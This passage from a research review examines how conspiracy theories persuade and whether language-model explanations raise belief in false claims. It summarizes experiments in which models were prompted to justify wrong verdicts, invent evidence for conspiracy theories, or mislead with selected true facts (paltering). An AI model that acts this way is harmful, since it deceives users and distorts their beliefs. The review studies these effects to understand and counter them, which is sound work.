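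The researchers designed the records so that both variants made the full set of symptoms equally probable, but in different ways. In one trial, the first variant had a descriptiveness of 0.175 and a co-explanation of 0.29, while the second had 0.125 and 0.40. (These are plain probabilities and ratios, without logarithms.) The product is about 0.05 for each variant, so a student who weighted both measures properly would have had no preference between the variants.

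Students chose the more descriptive variant 64% of the time when the two differed. Their preferences were almost unrelated to how strongly they endorsed conspiracy theories in general (a correlation of −0.07). This is evidence against the hypothesis about weights, but the task had a flaw. The variant with more two-symptom patients always scored as more descriptive, and 45 students said they chose the variant whose symptoms occurred together more often. They may have been looking for connections when they gave the answer that was scored as a preference for descriptiveness.

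*Connecting the dots* (van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio, 2017) reports five studies on whether believers see connections that aren't there. People who saw patterns in random coin tosses were more likely to believe in conspiracies and the supernatural, as were people who saw patterns in chaotic paintings. Seeing patterns in structured paintings was not linked to these beliefs. The last study suggests that belief can also lead people to see patterns. Changing people's belief in one conspiracy theory affected how much they saw patterns in world events, which in turn predicted their belief in unrelated theories.

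The link looks weaker in later work on vision. In *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise*, Hartmann and Müller (2023) found that people who reported seeing objects in images of pure noise tended to endorse conspiracy theories about COVID-19. But someone may report more objects because they see more patterns or because they are quicker to say yes. In *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, a study of 723 people, Müller and Hartmann (2023) separated these possibilities. They found a clear link between seeing illusory patterns and holding paranormal beliefs, but no clear link for conspiracy beliefs. Even the links they found were small compared with other differences between people.

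Belief in conspiracy theories is also linked to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two claims together more probable than one of them. In the best-known test, people read about a politically active woman called Linda, and many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. It would be the same mistake to think dumping and bribery together more likely than dumping. In two studies, the psychologists Robert Brotherton and Christopher French found that people with stronger conspiracy beliefs made this mistake more often, even on subjects unrelated to conspiracies.

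Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that overvaluing co-explanation could cause the conjunction fallacy, because Linda's feminism ties her job to her politics. But conspiracy believers might also commit the fallacy more often simply because they are less careful with probabilities. The link between conspiracy belief and the fallacy extends to neutral subjects, which fits either explanation equally well.

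Conspiracy theorists seem to write as if everything were connected. *Still very much dead and alive* (Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes a large network analysis that Miani, Thomas Hills and Adrian Bangerter published in 2022. It compared conspiracy texts with other texts and found the conspiracy texts highly interconnected, because unrelated topics kept appearing together. This is good evidence of how people present these theories, but it doesn't show that the connections are why readers believe them.

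### What makes a conspiracy theory believable?

People can see merits in conspiracy theories they don't believe. Mirabile and Horne (2019), in *Explanatory Virtues and Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, gave people short passages on four theories, including the claims that the US government organised the 9/11 attacks and that aircraft trails contain toxic chemicals. Some passages argued for the theory directly, and others attacked the official account. Participants then judged each theory's simplicity, coherence, breadth, technical language and account of a mechanism, and how much it made them feel they understood.

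In the first experiment, 301 people rated a theory on each virtue, and in the second, 335 people agreed or disagreed that a theory had each one. Those who already believed a theory saw more virtues in it, but nearly a third of those who didn't believe it still credited it with a given virtue. Direct arguments for a theory earned higher ratings than attacks on the official account for everything except technical language, although Mirabile and Horne had expected the attacks to make the theories look better. Pointing out errant data may therefore add less to a theory's appeal than offering a complete story, but the experiments measured how good the theories seemed, not whether the passages changed anyone's belief.

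Two further studies compared conspiracy theories with factual accounts of the same events. *The Compelling Complexity of Conspiracy Theories* (Marsh, Coachys and Kleinberg, 2022) asked 192 people how complex and how believable the explanations were. *Go Big or Go Hoax* (Marsh and Kleinberg, 2025) used 40 less familiar theories and asked 400 people how much each explanation covered and how well it would accommodate new discoveries. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 and how strongly each rating correlated with belief.

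| Quality | Rating: conspiracy theories | Rating: factual accounts | Correlation with belief: conspiracy theories | Correlation with belief: factual accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 45.7 | 41.1 | 0.45 | −0.13 |
| How much it explains | 32.3 | 45.3 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Fit with new discoveries | 35.1 | 55.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Keeley wrote that conspiracy theories always explain more than their rivals, but these participants thought the theories explained less. One reason may be that most participants didn't believe the theories, which averaged 26.4 out of 100 for believability. Keeley was also describing full theories, with years of collected anomalies, whereas the participants read only a few sentences.

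The strong correlations suggest that people who believe a conspiracy theory think it explains a lot, but Marsh and Kleinberg point out that either judgment could cause the other. The correlations also compare people with one another, so part of the relationship could come from some participants giving high ratings to everything. That can't fully explain it, because complexity ratings rose with belief for conspiracy theories but not for factual accounts. In a second experiment with 200 people, Marsh and colleagues invented conspiracy theories with the same number of parts as the factual accounts. Participants still thought the conspiracy theories were more complex.

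### Theories that can't both be true

*Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) reported something close to belief in contradictory conspiracy theories, which we wouldn't expect if people believed such theories because they cohere. Among 137 people, those who more strongly believed that Princess Diana faked her own death also more strongly believed that someone murdered her. Among 102 others, those who more strongly believed that Osama bin Laden was already dead when US forces raided his compound also more strongly believed that he was still alive.

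Wood and colleagues attributed this to a more general belief that the authorities are hiding something, which fits both theories about bin Laden. In their analysis, belief in a cover-up explained the correlation between the two. On this view, people accept both theories because they distrust the authorities, not because one theory supports the other.

Thagard's theory can accommodate this only if the distrust is strong. Suppose positive links with ECHO's default weight of 0.04 connect a belief in a cover-up to each of two contradictory theories, and a negative link of 0.06 connects the theories to each other. Accepting the cover-up and one theory satisfies links worth 0.10, while accepting all three claims satisfies only 0.08. Accepting both theories is better only when each link to the cover-up is stronger than the conflict between the theories.

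However, the correlation may not show that anyone believes both theories. Someone who thinks Diana died in an accident will strongly disagree both that she was murdered and that she faked her death. A group with many such people will produce a positive correlation even if nobody accepts either theory. Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, with four preregistered studies covering 7,641 people and 28 pairs of theories, and also asked participants whether they believed the official account.

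Across all participants, the average correlation was 0.40, much as Wood and colleagues would expect. It was 0.43 among people who believed the official account, but −0.13 among those who rejected it. For pairs in which someone was dead according to one theory and alive according to the other, it was −0.25. The results varied. In the large Dutch study, people who rejected the official account of climate change were still more likely to believe that climate change doesn't exist if they believed that it exists but humans don't cause it. On average, though, fewer than 3% of participants endorsed both theories in a pair.

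Miani and colleagues think that correlations are the wrong way to settle the question, because it can be reasonable to take two incompatible claims seriously. Someone who has lost their keys might give a 50% chance to the front door and 50% to the kitchen. The mistake is to give 90% to each. They therefore turned agreement ratings into probabilities and scored each pair by how far the total exceeded 1:

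I = (P(A) + P(B) − 1) / √2, or 0 if the total is 1 or less

They applied this to data from 8,590 people in eight earlier studies, including those of van Prooijen and colleagues. Among people above the midpoint on conspiracy belief, 58% had an excessive total for at least one pair, compared with 11% of the others. In their statistical model, the probability of being incoherent rose from 3% for the weakest believers to 91% for the strongest.

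These figures overstate how many people accept contradictory theories. On a five-point scale, the conversion turns "strongly disagree" into 0, the next answer into 0.25, and "strongly agree" into 1. Someone who strongly agrees that Diana was murdered and disagrees, but not strongly, that she faked her death therefore totals 1.25 and counts as incoherent. Most people would say that this person believes one theory and rejects the other. Strong believers also have fewer coherent answers available for the second theory, because agreeing firmly with the first leaves little probability for it.

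Miani and colleagues' new experiment avoids the problem of converting ratings. In it, 469 Americans read about invented events in Europe and gave explicit probabilities for pairs of explanations. In one story, a politician's daughter disappears from ski school and returns three days later. Two conspiratorial explanations were that her father had hidden her to misuse public funds and that she had escaped from people who were secretly forcing her to work. Two ordinary ones were that she had fallen from a cliff and that an avalanche had caught her.

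People with stronger conspiracy beliefs were more likely to give the two conspiratorial explanations a total above 100%, and they tended to exceed it by more. Belief strength had no reliable relationship with exceeding 100% for the two accidents. The same participants also judged other claims alongside their exact denials, which should total exactly 100%. Stronger believers were more likely to get these totals wrong, whether or not the claim involved a conspiracy. Miani and colleagues attribute some of the incoherence to a general inattention to logic and the rest to a conspiratorial worldview.

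This result supports the idea that a general belief can raise confidence in incompatible theories. But people can hold such a belief without valuing connections more than others do. They may just think secret wrongdoing is common, give each conspiratorial explanation a high probability, and not check whether the probabilities of incompatible theories add up to more than 1. In Wojtowicz and DeDeo's terms, they would differ from other people in the contextual factors, π(E), and not in the weight they give to co-explanation. That would also explain why Hattersley and colleagues found no link between conspiracy beliefs and a preference for co-explanation.

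If so, showing believers that their theories conflict may achieve little. Miani and colleagues describe experiments in which Marija Petrović and Iris Žeželj trained people to notice inconsistencies, asked them to reconcile incompatible claims, or confronted them with their own inconsistencies. None of this made people endorse the claims less, mostly because they found ways to explain the conflict away. AI, however, has had some success in reducing belief in conspiracy theories.

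### When there is a conspiracy

A high prior for a conspiracy is sometimes reasonable. If the plant's owners had bribed officials in two other towns, the resident might start with a credence of 0.3 in the rumour instead of 0.02. The resignation and the cancelled meeting would then raise it to 0.54, with the same likelihood ratio as before. A neighbour who knew nothing of the earlier bribes could reason equally well from the same two events and still think the rumour very unlikely.

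Liking explanations that connect many facts isn't a mistake either. Wojtowicz and DeDeo trace the idea to the 19th-century philosopher William Whewell, who thought a theory had a strong claim to truth when it also explained a class of facts that nobody had used to form it. Explaining such facts is much harder than fitting facts the theorist has already chosen. A conspiracy theory could pass this test by predicting a payment that investigators then found in the company's accounts.

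Keeley concludes that no list of features separates the conspiracy theories that deserve belief from those that don't. The suspicion that Nixon was involved in a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters sounded outlandish at first, as Wood and colleagues note, but it was correct. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition* gives the example of American activists who suspected that the government was infiltrating and undermining their movements. The FBI was doing this under a programme called COINTELPRO, which the public learned about after a group calling itself the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI stole documents from an FBI office and gave them to the press.

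## Do language-model explanations raise belief in false claims as well as true ones?

People wrote most of the explanations in the experiments so far. A chatbot that explains its answer gives the user both a verdict, which is a kind of testimony, and an explanation, and either could change what the user believes. Suppose the resident asks a chatbot whether the plant is dumping waste, and the chatbot answers 80% of such questions correctly, whether the true answer is yes or no. A bare "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and should raise the resident's credence from 0.2 to 0.5. If the resident also reads a story about bribery and ends up at 0.5, the story may have made no difference.

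To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see a verdict with an explanation to people who see only the verdict. They also need to include wrong verdicts. An explanation that moves people towards the verdict makes their beliefs more accurate when the verdict is right and less accurate when it is wrong, and averaging over both cases can hide these opposite effects. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier proposal to measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately for this reason.

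### Reasons for a wrong verdict

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans each rate 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), which gave 11,780 observations. After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. One group saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while the other also saw a reason. Everyone received some honest feedback and some deceptive feedback, which called a false headline true or a true one false.

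GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, generated the explanations by completing the phrases "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because", so it produced reasons for whichever verdict the researchers gave it. The researchers kept the better attempts, with one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. The table shows average final ratings, calculated from the published regression.

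| Headline and verdict | Verdict only | Verdict with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, rightly called false | 1.68 | 1.61 | −0.07 |
| False headline, wrongly called true | 2.39 | 2.64 | +0.25 |
| True headline, rightly called true | 3.62 | 3.77 | +0.15 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | 2.61 | 2.36 | −0.25 |

Explanations moved ratings towards the verdict in every row of the table, and moved them further when the verdict was wrong. The verdict itself had a larger effect than the explanation. Without an explanation, calling a false headline true instead of false raised its rating by 0.71, and calling a true headline false instead of true lowered its rating by 1.01. People still rated true headlines slightly above false ones after wrong verdicts alone, but they rated the false headlines higher when the wrong verdicts came with explanations.

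The article gives the added effect of deceptive explanations as 0.32 for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones, both statistically significant. These figures are larger than the changes in the table because they are interaction terms. For example, 0.32 is the gap between the 0.25 rise after a wrong verdict and the 0.07 fall after a right one.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones. On headlines, people changed their ratings by an average of 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. This comparison is weaker evidence because it includes the effect of the verdict and the researchers had not preregistered it. Also, someone who already doubts a false headline can lower their rating only a little when the AI agrees with them.

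Another 610 people rated trivia statements in the same way. The wrong verdicts moved their ratings of false statements even further, by 1.19 points, but adding an explanation made no significant difference. They may have had few opinions of their own on the subjects and simply taken the AI's word.

### More agreement and fewer questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used a newer model, GPT-4o. They gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, sometimes with an explanation. To get each explanation, the researchers had asked the model why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The table leaves out responses that came with links to sources.

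| Measure | Right answer only | Right answer, explained | Wrong answer only | Wrong answer, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Likely to ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

Agreement was higher for wrong answers partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Even so, an explanation raised confidence by 0.55 points when the answer was wrong, not much less than the 0.71 when it was right.

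The fall in follow-up questions was large for both right and wrong answers. This fits Trout's and Nguyen's suggestion that people stop inquiring once they feel they understand.

People may still do better with explanations than without them. Theta was right on half the questions, and the explanations raised participants' overall accuracy slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%. Participants gained 11 percentage points on the questions Theta got right and lost 4.6 on those it got wrong. Taken at face value, those figures would mean a net gain with any model that was right more than about 30% of the time. People can score better by agreeing more with a model that is usually right, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

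### Do readers check the reasoning?

People might be responding to the mere presence of a reason. Danry and colleagues tested this by classifying each explanation as logically valid or invalid. They counted an explanation as valid if the verdict would have to be true whenever the explanation was. By this definition, "The plant is dumping waste because it pumps untreated solvent into the river every night" is valid even if the plant pumps no solvent, while "The plant is dumping waste because it changed hands in the spring" is invalid even if the plant did change hands.

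Invalid explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines, with an effect of −0.35 on the rating scale (p = 0.02). The difference was not significant for true headlines. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the article describes an analysis of explained verdicts only, but its regression table lists all 11,780 observations, including those from people who saw no explanation.

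Kim and colleagues found something similar. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, for a "yes" answer to the question about Brazil, gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it wasn't. With only three inconsistent explanations, something else about those questions could account for the gap. Most participants still agreed with the wrong answer when its explanation was inconsistent, so if people do notice contradictions, they often don't act on them.

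Both results suggest that at least some people read the reasons. But the problems they caught were explanations that didn't fit the verdict or that contradicted themselves. Readers can spot the contradiction without knowing anything about Brazil. An explanation that is valid and consistent but rests on an invented fact would pass both checks, as the story about the bribe might.

Danry and colleagues found that people's scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference to how deceptive feedback on headlines affected them. People who claimed to know more about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. But they rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so the explanation may have made them feel well informed.

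People who trusted AI more were more strongly affected by its bare verdicts, as one would expect if a verdict works as testimony. Trust didn't significantly change the additional effect of explanations. This gives some reason to think that explanations don't work only by making people defer to the source, although Tešić and Hahn's results with human speakers suggest otherwise.

### Longer explanations and surer readers

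A good explanation might help readers judge how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in models' answers with the models' confidence, taken from the probabilities the models assigned to those answers. The 301 participants saw a question, a model's answer and an explanation, but not the model's probabilities, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

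One measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence, then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |confidence_m − accuracy_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total. If someone gave half the answers 90% confidence and only 60% of those were right, that group would add 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, to the error. By this measure readers did much worse than the models, mostly on the multiple-choice questions, because they overestimated how often the models were right.

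The experiment's design may partly explain this overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who had found chatbots reliable in daily life would reasonably have expected higher accuracy.

A second measure avoids much of this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

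| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the models' explanations could tell them apart only slightly better than chance. The explanations therefore conveyed very little of the information reflected in the models' confidence.

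Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. The shortest, used as a baseline, gave only a verdict and a level of certainty, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", with no reasons. Short explanations made readers more confident than this baseline, and long ones, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made them more confident still. The extra words didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers scored 0.54 on the second measure with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference by about four to one.

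Most participants probably lacked the knowledge to use the extra detail. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also gave their own answers, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They seem to have taken an explanation's length as a sign that the model's answer was reliable.

### Does more persuasive writing matter?

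If readers respond to superficial cues, more persuasive prose might have a larger effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested this with 320 people, who predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time, and a table of facts about the person. A quarter of the participants saw only these, while the rest also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extreme narrative. For the extreme version, the researchers asked for propaganda and logical fallacies, and one such narrative praised a 28-year-old executive for "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

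The narratives mostly interpreted facts that were already in the table. For instance, the executive worked only 28 hours a week, which might count against a high income. The neutral narrative suggested that bonuses and stock options could make up for the short hours. Like the bribe in the river story, this suggestion removed an objection without any evidence that the bonuses existed.

People followed the AI significantly more often when a neutral narrative explained why its prediction made sense than when they saw the prediction alone. Reliance didn't rise steadily as the narratives became more persuasive. The increase with a mildly persuasive narrative fell just short of significance, and the extreme narratives had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

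The extra reliance didn't improve accuracy, even though participants learned after every choice whether they had been correct. In an exploratory analysis, participants followed wrong predictions more often when they came with explanations, and the increase was at least as large as for correct predictions. Participants also took much longer to decide after reading the extreme narratives.

The lack of a measured gain in accuracy is only weak evidence that there was none. If a model is right 70% of the time and people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy should rise by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points. A study with 40 people in each group could easily miss such a small change. The narratives also seem to have made people less selective about which predictions to follow. This result is more informative, but it needs a confirmatory test.

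### When the readers are models too

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) argue that AI narratives work as cues to trust rather than as aids to judgment. Their experiments concerned another program's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the narratives and also played the part of the readers, so all 2,730 judgments came from models rather than people.

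In one experiment, judges had to say how large a forecast's error was, and some judgments came with a placebo, a narrative about a different week's forecast. The judges were right 45.0% of the time with no narrative, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo, and these differences were not statistically significant. Their average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 out of 5, respectively. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content. That slightly overstates the result, because the real narrative's effect on confidence was significant but the placebo's just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051).

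In another experiment, the researchers corrupted some of the data so that winter consumption looked too low and summer consumption too high. The narratives described the corrupted figures as if they made sense. The judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they saw no narrative, but only 15% when they saw one.

This shows how an explanation can make bad data look normal, which matters wherever one model checks another's work. It isn't evidence about human belief. Lukassen and colleagues think the problem could be worse in people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent text, but they didn't test this.

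### When explanations improve accuracy

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong.

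| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

These students followed the AI's right answers more often and also corrected more of its wrong ones, so their overall accuracy exceeded the AI's 60%. Even with the AI's explanations, they failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

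The effect of an explanation probably depends on the kind of question. A logical reasoning question gives readers everything they need to answer it, so they can check each step of an explanation against the text. The explanation can then help them see what they already had grounds to believe, as with the lorries that no longer collected the plant's waste. To check a claim about a headline or an obscure fact, readers have to look elsewhere.

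Cohen and colleagues suggest a related reason, that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. Their experiments with visual puzzles support this, although those experiments also used different models. In one, 27 students solved puzzles before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation in words or as a heatmap. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

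The result for logical reasoning needs to be replicated, because each group had only 20 people, all of them science, technology, engineering or mathematics students. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting the AI's mistakes, so one is probably an error. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Bo and colleagues (2025) found a less encouraging result with questions from the same admission test. When the AI was equally likely to be right or wrong, people who used its responses scored 4% lower than the AI alone.

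Explanations did not increase over-reliance in the fact-checking study published as *Show me the evidence* (2026), possibly because participants had evidence to check the explanations against. The paper also cites research in which explanations helped people detect untrustworthy news about as accurately as professional journalists.

### Older and newer models

GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 made many mistakes that current models would not, so their users would have seen explanations of false claims more often. But explanations from the newer GPT-4o still raised confidence in wrong answers and, in the exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions. ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people correct its mistakes, but Cohen and colleagues tested it only on logical reasoning, so the improvement could be due to the task rather than the model.

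*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* also tested its prompts on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Automated measures of persuasive language showed broadly the same pattern across the neutral, mild and extreme versions as with GPT-4o. No participants read the new texts, so it remains unclear whether readers would find the newer models' wrong predictions any easier to reject. A model that makes fewer mistakes may also explain the remaining ones more convincingly.

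## Is it the coherence or the evidence that persuades?

When a language model explains why a false headline is true, it can state further facts, real or invented, and connect them to the headline. Readers who end up believing the headline may have responded to the facts, the connections, or both.

A reader who believes an invented fact will treat it as evidence. So to explain why people change their minds, we need to look at apparent evidence, meaning statements that would be evidence if they were true. The coherence hypothesis is that connecting the claims in an explanation raises belief by more than the apparent evidence does alone.

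### Arguing for and against the same kind of theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 went on to discuss the theory with a chatbot, which the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. They then rated their belief again.

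In the third experiment, the instructions required the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In three others, they allowed it to invent evidence for either side. Another AI system with web access scored the accuracy of the model's factual claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring below 40 as false.

| Experiment and model | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
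|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards (1,092 people) | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2: standard GPT-4o (814 people) | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3: standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only (818 people) | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it. By the same fact-checking method, 91% of the theories were false, so arguing for the truth gave the model no clear advantage on average. It did make very large changes more common. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

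One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, this rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation in which the model corrected the false claims.

Both hypotheses can explain these results. A model that can invent facts can produce as much apparent evidence for a false theory as for the official account, and it can also connect everything into a coherent story. The share of false claims also does little to show which hypothesis is right. Gemini's share was more than twice Claude's, and Gemini raised belief less, but the two models differ in many other ways, and readers who can't tell true claims from false ones would treat both kinds as evidence.

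The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2. When the researchers asked it to promote a theory, it tried to in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%. As a result, belief fell by 14.0 points.

A higher belief rating after a conversation doesn't mean that someone is ready to defend the theory in public. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote mock social-media posts and said how likely they would be to share them. After a model argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the researchers asked a model to argue for a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with Claude, Grok and Gemini, and none of those increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory anyway, it fell by 20.8 points.

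### Misleading people with true statements

The third experiment comes closest to removing invented evidence while still letting the model arrange the facts. Telling the model to be accurate hardly changed its success in arguing against theories, but it cut the effect of arguing for them from 11.9 points to 4.6.

Part of this drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. Often it began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of the standard model in the second experiment, or between 7 and 8 points. These figures suggest that noncompliance accounts for only about half of the drop and that the rest came from weaker persuasion when the model did comply, although Costello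 and colleagues attribute the drop largely to noncompliance.

That weaker persuasion suggests that invented evidence had accounted for some of the effect. But a model using almost entirely true claims still made people noticeably surer of theories that were nearly all false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A model can do it by picking out suggestive facts, leaving out context, or pairing two true claims to imply a false one.

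In the river case, a chatbot might tell the resident that the inspector resigned three weeks after the sale and that the new owners cancelled the plant's waste-collection contract. Both statements could be true even if the inspector had announced his retirement a year earlier and the owners had hired a cheaper firm. A fact-checker who checked each statement separately would find no errors.

In each experiment, the researchers also looked at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. In those where the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. These increases were close to the averages for all conversations in which it argued for the theory, so the model did not need many false claims to persuade people.

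This comparison is less reliable than the main results because the researchers did not randomly assign which conversations would be accurate. The most accurate ones may have been about theories that contained more truth or had more real oddities to mention. The groups were also small (94 to 132 people each), and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data.

### The case that evidence does the work

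Most of the support for the view that evidence persuades comes from experiments on reducing belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their particular reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist evidence. These results suggest that earlier attempts at correction may have failed because the evidence wasn't good enough or didn't address people's own reasons.

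The journal *Science* later published an expression of concern about the article. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

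In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers compared eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. The AI still reduced belief when people knew it was trying to change their minds, when they had to debate it, when it was concise, and when it gave factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

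This is strong evidence that facts are necessary for an AI to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. The result for concise answers also makes it unlikely that the effect depends on length. But removing the counterevidence also removes the facts an argument would connect, so the experiment doesn't show that the facts would have worked as well without the connections. Even an AI that only offers information has to choose facts that bear on the person's reasons and explain their relevance. Coherence may also matter more for convincing people of a story than for talking them out of one, since a single fact that doesn't fit may be enough to discredit it.

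The researchers also found that only reasoning-based tactics significantly accounted for the change in belief. Such a category can easily include both evidence and coherence, so this finding doesn't clearly favour evidence. In a later study by some of the same researchers, the corresponding category covers citing known facts, pointing out that evidence is missing, and arguing that an ordinary explanation is more plausible. The last could work by offering people a more coherent story.

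*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people are persuaded because they defer to AI. Among 955 participants, the conversations still worked when people thought they were talking to a human. This rules out an effect that depends on AI's reputation, but people might defer to a knowledgeable human too. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued, so the source seems to matter to some extent.

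### Counting claims

Political persuasion is a broader test, because the models have to raise support for positions as well as reduce it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that models were most persuasive when they filled conversations with factual claims. The researchers randomly assigned people to models with different prompts, then measured how closely the average number of claims the model made under each prompt was related to people's average attitude afterwards.

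Because people were randomly assigned to prompts, the prompts that produced more claims didn't just reach more persuadable people. But a prompt that leads a model to state more facts may also lead it to write more, sound more confident and organise its case better. The relationship between claims and attitudes could reflect any of these.

In general, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. If people are moved by the number of apparent facts and can't check them during the conversation, a model can include doubtful ones without becoming much less persuasive.

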